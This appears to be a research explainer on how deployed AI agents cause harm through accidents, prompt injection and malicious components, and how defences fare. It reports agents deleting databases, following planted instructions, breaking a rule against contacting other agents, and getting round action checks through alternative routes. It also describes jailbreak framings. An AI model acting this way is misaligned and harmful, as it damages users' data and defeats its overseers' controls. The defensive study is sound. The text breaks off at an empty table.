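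Among the other causes, unchecked authority led to harm most often. In 19 rebuilds where an agent could take a drastic step without approval, the models did harm in 29% to 44% of sessions, and every model did harm more often than under prompt injection. Wrong targets, the most common cause of harm in real use, led to harm in 17% to 21% of sessions. The models differed most on instruction disregard, where neither GPT model did any harm and the other three did harm in 23% to 30% of sessions.

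Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues later ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 and reported results for 63 of the rebuilds. It did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. The other 45 are missing because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on 30 and a set-up error excluded 15. Blocking a reply may itself prevent harm, so these gaps make it hard to estimate the newer model's rate on the whole set.

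### The published exploits mostly failed

Twelve of the rebuilds recreate well-known injection exploits against shipped products, including EchoLeak. The five models did harm in 2 of 180 sessions in these tests. That could mean current models recognise these attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, called the planted requests in EchoLeak an attack and refused them.

But the models often had no chance to fail. In 58 of the 166 sessions with logs, the planted text never reached the model. Some rebuilds also lacked a part of the product that the exploit needed. Four of the exploits rely on the application loading an image from the agent's reply, as in the EchoLeak attack described earlier. A rebuild without that feature can't leak data this way, even if the model follows the planted instructions.

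Wang and colleagues therefore restored missing details of this kind and made the same changes to the controls. They reran eight of the twelve exploits. Five worked on the older GPT-4.1-mini, and between zero and four worked on each of the five main models. The harm rates in the table exclude these reruns, so they probably understate what injection can do in the real products.

Models could also have learned about famous incidents during training. To check this, the researchers showed three models the opening of each rebuild, and the models named the right incident in 12 of 108 cases. Harm occurred in 7 of those 12 cases and in 48 of the other 96, so recognising the incident seems to have made little difference. Training on similar attacks could still help a model that has never seen the specific attack.

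The study's most prominent figure, that it reproduced 89% of its 108 cases, also reflects the follow-up rounds. It counts a case as reproduced if any model, including much weaker ones, did harm in even one session, sometimes after changes to the rebuild. In the first runs, at least one of the five main models did harm in 57 cases, or 53%. Another 23 were reproduced only with an older or weaker model. In one of these, the Lobstar Wilde wallet transfer, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake and the five newer models did not.

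### What led to the harmful step

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with one change at a time. They counted a change as identifying a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

| What the test found | Sessions (of 208) |
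|---|---|
| The task asked for the harmful step | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 |
| The agent needed the user to repeat a rule | 32 |
| The agent followed a third party's text, with no attacker | 21 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| A rare slip that the model seldom repeated | 14 |

The harm in a session can have several causes. At least one change removed the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those 118 (80%, but only 45% of all 208), the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. Most of the sessions in which the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (22) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (15).

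The 208 sessions are a selection. They include 34 from GPT-5.6-luna, although it did harm in 64 of its main sessions. We therefore can't use the 13 sessions with an attacker's text to estimate what share of the harm such text causes.

The label "never saw the hazard" is also an inference, applied when a warning halved the harm, whether the warning came early or just before the step. A separate reading of transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found that in 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the hazard had appeared in some tool output before the agent acted. The agent did not name the danger in any of the 164. "Failed to recognise" would describe many of these sessions better than "never saw".

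*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference more directly, again with no attacker. Its agents worked through 600 office tasks, each in several versions. Every screen is harmless on its own, and only the combination is dangerous. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the water temperature as 40°C, and another notes that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. A server log records which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed.

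The open-weight and flagship general-purpose models made the harmful booking or its equivalent in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's request included one sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%, even though the pages were the same. The agents had opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, so missing information wasn't the main problem. One DeepSeek model described the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking.

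The same warning stopped agents far more often when it was in the user's request than when it appeared on a screen. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with budget limits in place of safety limits and found that agents also made poor use of budget limits shown on screen. Agents therefore seem to have trouble using facts from the screen in general, though they used safety facts somewhat better than budgets.

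Five set-ups using proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, causing harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of the five achieved this partly by doing less, completing only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. But GPT-6.1-sol on its low-effort setting completed 84% of the harmless versions, with harm in 3.6% of runs. This is encouraging evidence that accidents of this kind can become rare, at least on tasks where the facts are on the screen and the agent only has to combine them.

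Sometimes agents get the idea for a harmful action from their environment, even though the task never mentions it. Wang and colleagues recreated only the first stage of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents began to coordinate without permission. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers, and half of the agents lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When a line in the settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When that line listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

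In another run, the prompt forbade messaging other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That prompt also included a sentence about scoring that wasn't in the original reports, so we can't isolate the effect of the rule. No agent passed a key to another in the main run, and an offline test could not recreate the later break-in. The experiment shows how coordination can begin, but this falls well short of an attack on another company.

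### How far the rates carry over to deployed agents

Harm rates depended far more on the incident than on the model. Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2%. All five models did harm in 18 of the rebuilds, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. A different choice of incidents could therefore considerably change the averages and the comparison between attacks and accidents.

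Under prompt injection, the models ranged from causing no harm to causing harm in 28% of sessions. Those differences largely disappear in an average over many incidents on which every model behaved alike, so the 2% figure should not reassure anyone choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' text.

Wang and colleagues chose the incidents for variety, so the rebuilds are not a representative sample of what a typical agent encounters. The researchers grouped the catalogue into 38 classes by where the agent worked and what went wrong. They took one or two well-documented incidents from each class, then added others. Fourteen classes contain only one incident, and the largest contains 27.

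For incidents without an attacker, this may not matter much. Weighting the four main causes by how often each caused harm in real use gives roughly 22% to 33% across the five models, close to the 20% to 31% in the table. The attackers' average, however, changes sharply with the share of malicious components.

A harm rate estimates only $p$, the chance of failure once the situation has arisen. Every accident session starts with a hazard in place, and every component session starts with an attacker who has already persuaded someone to install something. The experiment does not measure how often either situation arises, or how much harm the average failure does.

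With only three runs per model, the results could also owe a lot to chance. Even if five models do no harm in 15 sessions altogether, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. To check the results' stability, the researchers ran 15 of the rebuilds 30 more times each with GPT-5.6-luna. The same rebuilds led to harm as before, and no others did. Rates changed, in one case from 1 in 3 to 12 in 30, but the controls produced no harm in 600 sessions.

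The rebuilds are another source of error. A second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm at nearly the same rate in both sets, 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But in 5 of the 11 incidents, the harm occurred in one version and not the other. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

The attackers in the main runs use text from the original report and don't change it when a model refuses. A determined attacker would try something else, as Nasr and colleagues did against 12 published defences. Accidental damage to a shared database doesn't depend on an attacker adapting. The attack rates are therefore closer to a lower bound than the accident rates are, at least for targets that a skilled attacker would spend time on.

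Accident rates could be too low for a different reason. Seven of the 12 incidents that no model reproduced were destructive actions or cloud failures, including one version of the Terraform deletion. The reports gave the harmful command but little of the earlier conversation and tool output, so the rebuilds may lack whatever led the real agent to run it.

Shipped products repeated few of the accidents. The researchers ran ten of the destructive incidents in OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts switched off. Both products failed in only one of the ten, and they failed in it every time. The files in that incident were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, and the agents lost the documents by copying the placeholders and deleting the originals. In the recreated Replit incident, both products stopped to ask permission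 because of the code freeze.

The products don't seem to have made GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 safer. Each did harm in 3 of 30 sessions in its product, while in the researchers' own simple agent program one did harm in 3 of 30 and the other in 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran only in the simple program, did harm in four of the ten incidents. It seems more likely that GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually handle these ten incidents well. The researchers did not run the injection exploits in shipped products, so accidents and attacks can't be compared there.

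### The same harmful goal in different words

Attackers can also choose how openly to ask for harmful actions. When Ding and colleagues rewrote their harmless-sounding requests as openly malicious ones, agents did much less harm. The underlying tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that harmless-sounding wording makes agents less cautious.

Their comparison with prompt injection is weaker evidence. Across six combinations of model and defence, harm was on average 1.9 times as common on their own benign instructions as on VPI-Bench, a set of prompt injections that appear on screen. The gap comes mainly from the weaker open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73% of the time on the benign instructions and 65.3% on the injection tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 48% and 44.3% of the time. Many of the benign instructions also lead the agent to a hidden attacker, so even these small gaps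 don't measure the difference in harm between accidents and attacks.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varies the form of the request more systematically. It starts with 117 harmful instructions for agents with access to a real operating system, such as adding an entry to the file that controls remote login or sending a login token to an unknown mailbox. It then presents each goal in six other ways. Two claim that the request is part of a security exercise or a debugging session, two rely on a malicious skill, and two place the instruction in a file or web page for the agent to read.

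Other agents inspected the operating system before and after each test and restored it between tests. The inspections matter because in about 3% to 5% of cases an OpenClaw agent refused the request in its reply even though the operation had gone through. In a sample of 351 cases, automatic and human verdicts on what had happened to the system differed only 2% of the time.

OpenClaw agents carried out between 40.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.5% (DeepSeek-v3.2) of the instructions given as plain requests. The next table shows the results of the same tests on Hermes Agent, another open-source agent program.

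| Form of the request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 46.7% | 75.5% |
| Presented as a red-team exercise | 0.6% | 84.1% |
| Presented as a debugging session | 1.7% | 79.5% |
| With a skill that claims extra privileges | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| With a skill that claims a test environment | 64.7% | 83.5% |
| Hidden in a local file | 36.5% | 80.3% |
| Hidden on a web page | 30.8% | 83.2% |

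Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out nearly half of the plain requests but almost none of the same requests when they came with a story about authorised testing. DeepSeek-v3.2 complied slightly more often when given the story. The pattern on OpenClaw was similar. Depending on the model, an attacker who adds typical jailbreak language may therefore do worse than one who simply asks.

Malicious skills raised the attack success rate on both models and both agent programs, which fits the high harm rates for components in the rebuilt incidents. Hiding instructions in files and web pages had a less consistent effect, slightly raising the rate for Claude on OpenClaw but lowering it on Hermes. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the OpenClaw results that indirect attacks consistently succeed most often, but on Hermes the highest rate for DeepSeek-v3.2 came from directly claiming that the request was part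 of a red-team exercise.

The rates for plain requests probably overstate the harm. Some of the instructions, such as stopping a machine's remote login service, are ordinary administration if they come from the machine's owner, and the test gives the agent little reason to doubt that they do. When an agent asks whether the user is sure, the simulated user says yes. The test therefore counts it as a failure when an agent checks with the user and then obeys, although that might be the right response to the real owner.

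The experiment compares seven ways of asking for harm. None is an ordinary task with an accidental hazard, so the experiment can't rank attacks against accidents, and none uses text from an optimiser. It does show that attacks written in ordinary words can differ widely in how often they succeed. In Claude's results on Hermes, the success rate ranged from 0.6% to 64.7% as the wording and channel changed, a wider gap than between any two models in the rebuilt incidents.

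## Which defences stop which failures?

Defences against prompt injection do little about accidents, because most accidents involve no hostile text. Limiting what an agent can do helps against both accidents and attacks, provided the agent can still do its job. Asking a person to approve risky actions could in principle stop almost any failure, but people who see many requests approve nearly all of them.

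### How defences did on the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of their rebuilds with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these, they wrote an adaptive variant, which reaches the same harm by a route that takes the defence into account. The table shows the total number of harmful sessions across all five models.

| Kind of defence | Basic tests | Adaptive variants |
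|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

A tool-layer check is a rule in the software between the model and its tools, such as a list of permitted websites or a cap on spending. Without any defence, the five models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, so every kind of defence seems to have helped.

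These conditions favour the defences, because a fix designed for one incident should stop that incident. Each kind of defence also ran on a different set of rebuilds, and the adaptive variants cover fewer of them, so rephrasing may not explain the whole rise from 4% to 28% for tool-layer checks. The two zeros are uncertain because each model had only 27 sessions with confirmation, and a model that does no harm in 27 sessions could still have a true harm rate of about 12%. The results also don't separate incidents with an attacker from those without one, so any judgement about which class a defence stops has to rest partly on how the defence works.

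### Filters and labels

An injection filter is a classifier that scans text before the agent reads it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Labelling methods such as spotlighting mark untrusted text in the prompt to show that the model should treat it only as information. Neither defence removes any of the agent's permissions, so each fails whenever the classifier or model it relies on makes a mistake.

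Labels and instructions were least effective on the most vulnerable models. With this kind of defence, Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 11 of 39 sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10 of 39, while GPT-5.6-luna did none. In the adaptive variants, Gemini and DeepSeek did harm every time and the other three models never did, but each model had only three sessions. The category also includes rules in the system prompt and a second model that monitors actions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of labels.

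Claude Code's Auto Mode combines a filter on what the agent reads with a check on what it does. No injection succeeded in the outside test mentioned earlier, but that is weak evidence of how much either part contributes, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks switched off, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test gives better evidence for a similar check in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. However, the testers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model rather than against either product's check, and Nasr and colleagues have shown how much difference this can make to the results.

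None of these defences would have saved SaaStr's database. The agent read ordinary project files and ran an ordinary command, so a filter would have had nothing to flag.

### Permissions and separate credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. In the Replit case, the agent could have had a login that opened only a test database. The live records would then have been out of its reach, whether it misread the settings, broke the code freeze or obeyed an attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use, because wrong targets and unchecked authority caused most of the harm in real use.

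OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task and one resource. A coding agent, for instance, might be able to propose a change to a repository but not merge it. The system that holds the data should enforce these limits, so that they still apply if the agent makes a mistake or is manipulated.

Removing access is more robust than checking the form of an action. In one rebuild, a check kept agents away from paths a website had listed as off limits. The adaptive variant put the data at an unlisted path, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In another, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the variant was a request for the balances as an attached spreadsheet.

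A third check, tested in a rebuild of the Medicare portal incident, stopped the agent from filling in a saved password on a site that the user hadn't named. The variant offered a button that reused the saved session instead, and GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three test sessions. Nobody was attacking the agent in the original incident, and an ordinary website could easily have such a button, so this kind of check can fail in an accident too. An agent with no saved sign-in would have had neither a password to fill in nor a session to reuse.

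Agents also tend to look for another route when one is blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, notes that they do this by design after a user denies a request. The study also found that practitioners saw agents do more than they were asked, even when the agents stayed within their permissions.

An example in OpenAI's guide shows why permissions alone can't prevent this. An agent that pays invoices tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that its work can continue. The rules may permit the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. The deployer would need a narrower rule, such as allowing payments only for approved invoices and sending new commitments to a person.

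Some jobs also need the permissions that make an agent dangerous. In an SC Media article sponsored by the security company Sophos, a Sophos employee points out that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent with internet access from leaking secrets it legitimately holds. Keeping the credential in a separate program helps, but if the agent still writes the web request, an attacker may be able to get the request and the credential sent to a hostile address. A stricter design lets the agent choose only from fixed operations, and the separate program makes the request. The employee found no single project that fully provides this.

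### Checking who is asking

The agent Ash accepted an impostor in a new private channel because it judged identity from what it could see in that conversation. Software could check identity more reliably by reading the account's permanent ID in every channel and passing it to the mail tool, which would return only messages that person is allowed to read. The stranger who obtained 124 email records would then have received few emails besides their own, however urgent the request sounded.

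OpenAI recommends establishing who is acting, on whose behalf and for what purpose each time an agent asks for access. Identity alone isn't enough, since a verified colleague may have no right to see the payroll. Checking identity also does little against planted text and accidents, because in both cases the request usually comes from the real owner. Someone who has stolen the owner's account would pass the check too.

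Verifying identity is the most direct defence against strangers who simply ask, but none of the studies discussed here measured how many such attacks it stops. Ash's one success with a permanent ID is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Asking a person first

Confirmation pauses the agent before a risky action until somebody approves it. No harm occurred when it was used in the rebuilt incidents, but the "user" was a program that approved only actions requested in the task. A human user can get tired or forget the task. The test also included no adaptive attacks, such as one that makes a harmful action look like a necessary step.

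Confirmation may also keep agents from finishing their work. GPT-5.6-luna completed the task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the prompt or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed. The other four models completed the task in a larger share of sessions with confirmation (63% to 81%) than without it (51% to 66%). The two conditions cover different rebuilds, so these higher rates don't show that confirmation helps agents work, and it is hard to generalise from GPT-5.6-luna's lower rate.

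Real users behave differently from the simulated one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to the actions they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto Mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

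The results imply that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If other people review requests as these testers did, putting a person behind the check adds very little protection. A developer protecting a live database might do better, because testers who don't own the code have little to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

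Evidence from elsewhere points the same way:

- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge the action.
- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same repositories.
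- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users about their habits. Only 3 read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

The code reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. That explanation fits the testers less well, because they approved obviously dangerous commands more often as the session went on.

Better approval requests could help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only a one-line raw command. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it may authorise anything in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing users whether they could undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are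 hard to reverse.

The alternative is to let software review most actions. Auto Mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it can stop accidents as well as attacks. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete machines that were running training jobs.

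Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto Mode. People chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work, so Auto Mode's check may not account for the whole difference. Rehberger showed that attacks can also get past the check. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

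### Backups and actions that can be undone

A backup lowers the average loss, which is $s$ in the yardstick from the first section, but doesn't make an agent less likely to fail. It works the same way whether a deletion came from an honest mistake, a stranger's request or a skilled attack.

Backups must be kept where the agent can't reach them, unlike at PocketOS. Someone also has to check that the copies contain the actual data, since an agent may copy only empty placeholders, as in the iCloud incident.

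Deployers can make other actions reversible by delaying them, for example by having an assistant move mail to a bin that empties after a month or save a reply as a draft. Neither measure can recover data that has already reached a stranger or reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. OpenAI also notes that if an agent can read confidential records to draft a message, approving the message doesn't undo the reading, and the data might still leave by another route.

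Data loss was the most common harm in real use in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, so backups could have reduced the damage in a large share of cases. How many victims were able to restore their data is unknown.

### Approving a component's exact content

Users often approve a tool by name and never look at it again, although its publisher may change it later. The agent program can detect such changes with a hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of text. Any change to the text almost certainly produces a different code. The program stores the tool's hash at approval and checks it at every call. If the hash has changed, the tool stops working until somebody approves the new version.

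Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of approval on a rebuilt incident in which a tool's description changed after the tool was approved. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description. The hash check didn't depend on the models detecting the change, so it worked equally well however easily they could be deceived.

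A hash protects only the content it covers, so a remote server can change its behaviour without changing its hashed description. A hash also doesn't help if the component was malicious from the start, as with the ClawHavoc skills, because it only guarantees that the user keeps getting the version they approved.

Connectors like those PromptArmor tracked change so often that requesting approval for every change would soon add to the fatigue described above. OpenAI recommends reviewing a connector again only when a change is meaningful, for instance when a read-only connector gains the ability to write, and blocking the new function until that review is complete.

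### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that its origin doesn't permit. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the basic threat as an email that tells an assistant to forward all its owner's mail to a third party.

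Suppose an owner asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Dana. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outsider. Following TechSpot's account of the design, CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. A "privileged" model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends the date to Dana.
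2. A secure interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools, so it can't forward anything even if the hidden instruction deceives it.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks where everything came from. The owner named Dana as the recipient, and the date came from the email. If the policy allows the owner to pass on such details, the message goes out.

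The program never had a step for forwarding the mailbox, and the email couldn't add one. If the owner had asked the assistant to send the date to whoever the email named, the recipient would have come from untrusted text. The interpreter could then have blocked the message or asked the owner. According to *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025), these boundaries still hold if an attacker has compromised one of the models.

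The supplier can still give a false date, and Dana will receive it. The design also works poorly when the owner says "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model can't write a useful plan without knowing what the email says.

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, attaches labels for trust and confidentiality to data as the agent reads it. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, and only people who could read all of the sources may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no hostile text. Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered mail. One email, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. After the agent has read both, the people allowed to read its reply are

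$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

So the agent can't send Marco the reply on its own. If Priya had copied him on her email, he would be in both sets and the agent could send it.

Data-flow tracking can stop accidental leaks as well as injected ones. It would probably not have stopped the Replit deletion, where the agent used trusted files and a permitted command. It would not have stopped the OpenClaw assistant from deleting emails either. Microsoft suggests that tools marked as destructive could always require human review, but that protection would come from the reviewer rather than from data-flow tracking.

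In the rebuilt incidents, adaptive variants beat data-flow tracking only on Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 2 of 12 sessions, and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1 of 12. Data-flow tracking also interfered less with GPT-5.6-luna's work than confirmation did, and the model completed 18 of 27 tasks with tracking on. This is the best result for any defence that faced an adaptive test, but there were few sessions, and some combined tracking with other defences.

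Production use is still at an early stage. A writer for SC Media found in 2026 that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, and GitHub's Copilot CLI has experimental support that users must switch on. GitHub's tool server can also label its results. In its two accounts of these features, Microsoft does not report how many working agents use them or how many attacks and accidents they have stopped.

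Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists some practical problems. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its output as trusted and public. Once an agent has read anything untrusted, the rest of the session normally counts as untrusted too, which can block harmless actions. If the developer has blocked actions sent to a person for approval, that person may get more requests. Newer designs could reduce this problem. One of them, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources influenced the specific details of a sensitive call (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026).

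### The Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies has all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person check each message to a new recipient. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Meta mentions human approval as one form of supervision, so the evidence on approval fatigue applies here too.

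The rule is meant to limit the worst effects of prompt injection, and it can stop both crude and skilled attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising the hostile text. It offers little protection from accidents. One of Meta's approved examples is an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems, as long as it reads only trusted data. The Replit agent was in a similar position when it deleted a database without any untrusted input. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

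The rule can also fail to stop a malicious component. A mail server that secretly copies every message does harm even if all the text the agent reads is trustworthy.

### Warning the agent about the hazard

Agents often fail to recognise a hazard, so Wang and colleagues tried telling them about it. They gave each model the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had failed most often, most of which had no attacker, and changed one thing at a time. With no change, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

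| Change | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Neutral note of the same length after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating only the fact | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% (1 of 40, Claude Sonnet 4.6) to at most 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

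In the Replit rebuild, the full note said that running the tests would delete the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm far less often when the note included the consequence than when it gave only the fact, which still left harm in 58% of sessions. The results with the neutral note show that an interruption alone did not make the agents more careful. Some rebuilds had no rule to repeat or no safe method to name, so those rows cover fewer cases.

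The researchers recommend placing the warning at the step where the agent acts, but their separate test of individual harmful steps had more mixed results. In 53 sessions, the warning worked whether it was in the first or the last tool output. It worked only in the last output in 6 sessions and only in the first in 19. Repeating the warning after every output, as in the main experiment, covers both cases.

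A deployer can write such a warning only for a known hazard. The researchers knew what would go wrong because they had built each hazard themselves. A company that knew its tests would wipe the live database could connect them to a different database, which is safer than relying on a warning. Warnings make more sense for known hazards that are hard to remove, such as a folder that mixes real files with placeholders.

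Software can produce some warnings without anyone foreseeing the particular accident. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code, Auto Mode's checker receives a report of which changes are unsaved. This catches a known type of hazard in a new situation, but someone must have thought of that type first. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would keep heeding warnings if many were irrelevant.

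### Defences against each class

The table gives untrusted components their own column, as before. "Untested" marks entries based only on how the defence works, because none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

| Defence | No-attacker failure | Plain-language attack | Sophisticated attack | Untrusted component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filters and labels | No | Partly, depending on the model | Weak once the attacker adapts | Untested |
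| Least privilege, separate credentials | Yes, if the task doesn't need the access | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but attackers can evade checks on an action's form | Limits the damage (untested) |
| Verified identity | No | Stops strangers' direct requests (untested), not planted text | Same limits (untested) | No |
| Human confirmation | Yes with a simulated user, much less with tired people | Same | No adaptive test | Only if the request reveals the harm (untested) |
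| Automatic check of actions | Partly, on the vendor's own evidence | Partly | Rehberger's attack got through | Untested |
| Backups, reversible actions | Repairs deletions, not leaks or payments (untested) | Same (untested) | Same, if the attacker can't reach the backup (untested) | Same (untested) |
| Approval by exact content | No | No | No | Stops later changes to the approved content, not original malice |
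| Data-flow tracking | Some leaks, not deletions | Strong in small tests | Promising, with few adaptive tests | Untested |
| Rule of Two | No | Limits the worst injections (untested) | Same (untested) | No |
| Hazard warnings | Yes, for known hazards and some models | Untested | Untested | Untested |

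## How should a deployer set priorities?

A deployer can compare the three classes by expected yearly loss, which is how often a situation arises in a year multiplied by the chance of failure and the average loss. Nobody has published reliable figures for all three, so the figures below are invented and describe one company that uses several agents.

| Class | Situations a year | Chance of failure | Average loss | Incidents a year | Expected yearly loss |
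|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-attacker failure | 100 hazards | 20% | \$5,000 | 20 | \$100,000 |
| Plain-language attack | 200 attempts | 5% | \$20,000 | 10 | \$200,000 |
| Sophisticated attack | 2 attempts | 50% | \$1 million | 1 | \$1 million |

Accidents make up 20 of the 31 incidents but only about 8% of the loss. Ranking the classes by number of incidents gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by loss.

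Now suppose that skilled attackers try only once in ten years. Their expected loss falls to 0.1 × 50% × \$1 million, or \$50,000 a year, and they drop from first place to last. They cost as much as accidents when

$$N \times 0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

which gives $N = 0.2$, or one attempt every five years. Hardly any company has used agents for long enough to know from its own records whether it faces an attempt every five years or every ten. Frequency alone therefore can't rank the classes, but a small error in the frequency of a rare, expensive event can change the ranking.

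Uncertainty about $N$ can also raise the estimate. Suppose the company sees a 90% chance that it faces one attempt in ten years and a 10% chance that it faces two a year. On average it should expect 0.29 attempts a year, at a cost of \$145,000, which is more than accidents cost. Because nobody can check the 10% guess, this result is a better reason to gather information than to make a large purchase.

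Averages also hide the timing of losses. Twenty accidents at \$5,000 each are a regular expense. An average of \$50,000 a year from skilled attacks means losing \$1 million about once in 20 years, with roughly a 22% chance of at least one such loss in any five-year period. A company that couldn't survive a \$1 million loss should give skilled attacks more weight than their average cost suggests.

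### Spending on defences

A deployer should spend first on the defence that removes the most loss for its cost. This may not be a defence against the class with the largest loss, and one defence may reduce several kinds of loss.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that separate credentials and tested backups cut losses from accidents by 50%, from plain-language attacks by 25% and from sophisticated attacks by 10%. The deployer could instead pay experts to find and fix the weaknesses a skilled attacker would use, which would cut losses from sophisticated attacks by 40% but leave the other losses unchanged.

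| Defence | Yearly cost | Loss removed with two skilled attempts a year | Loss removed with one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
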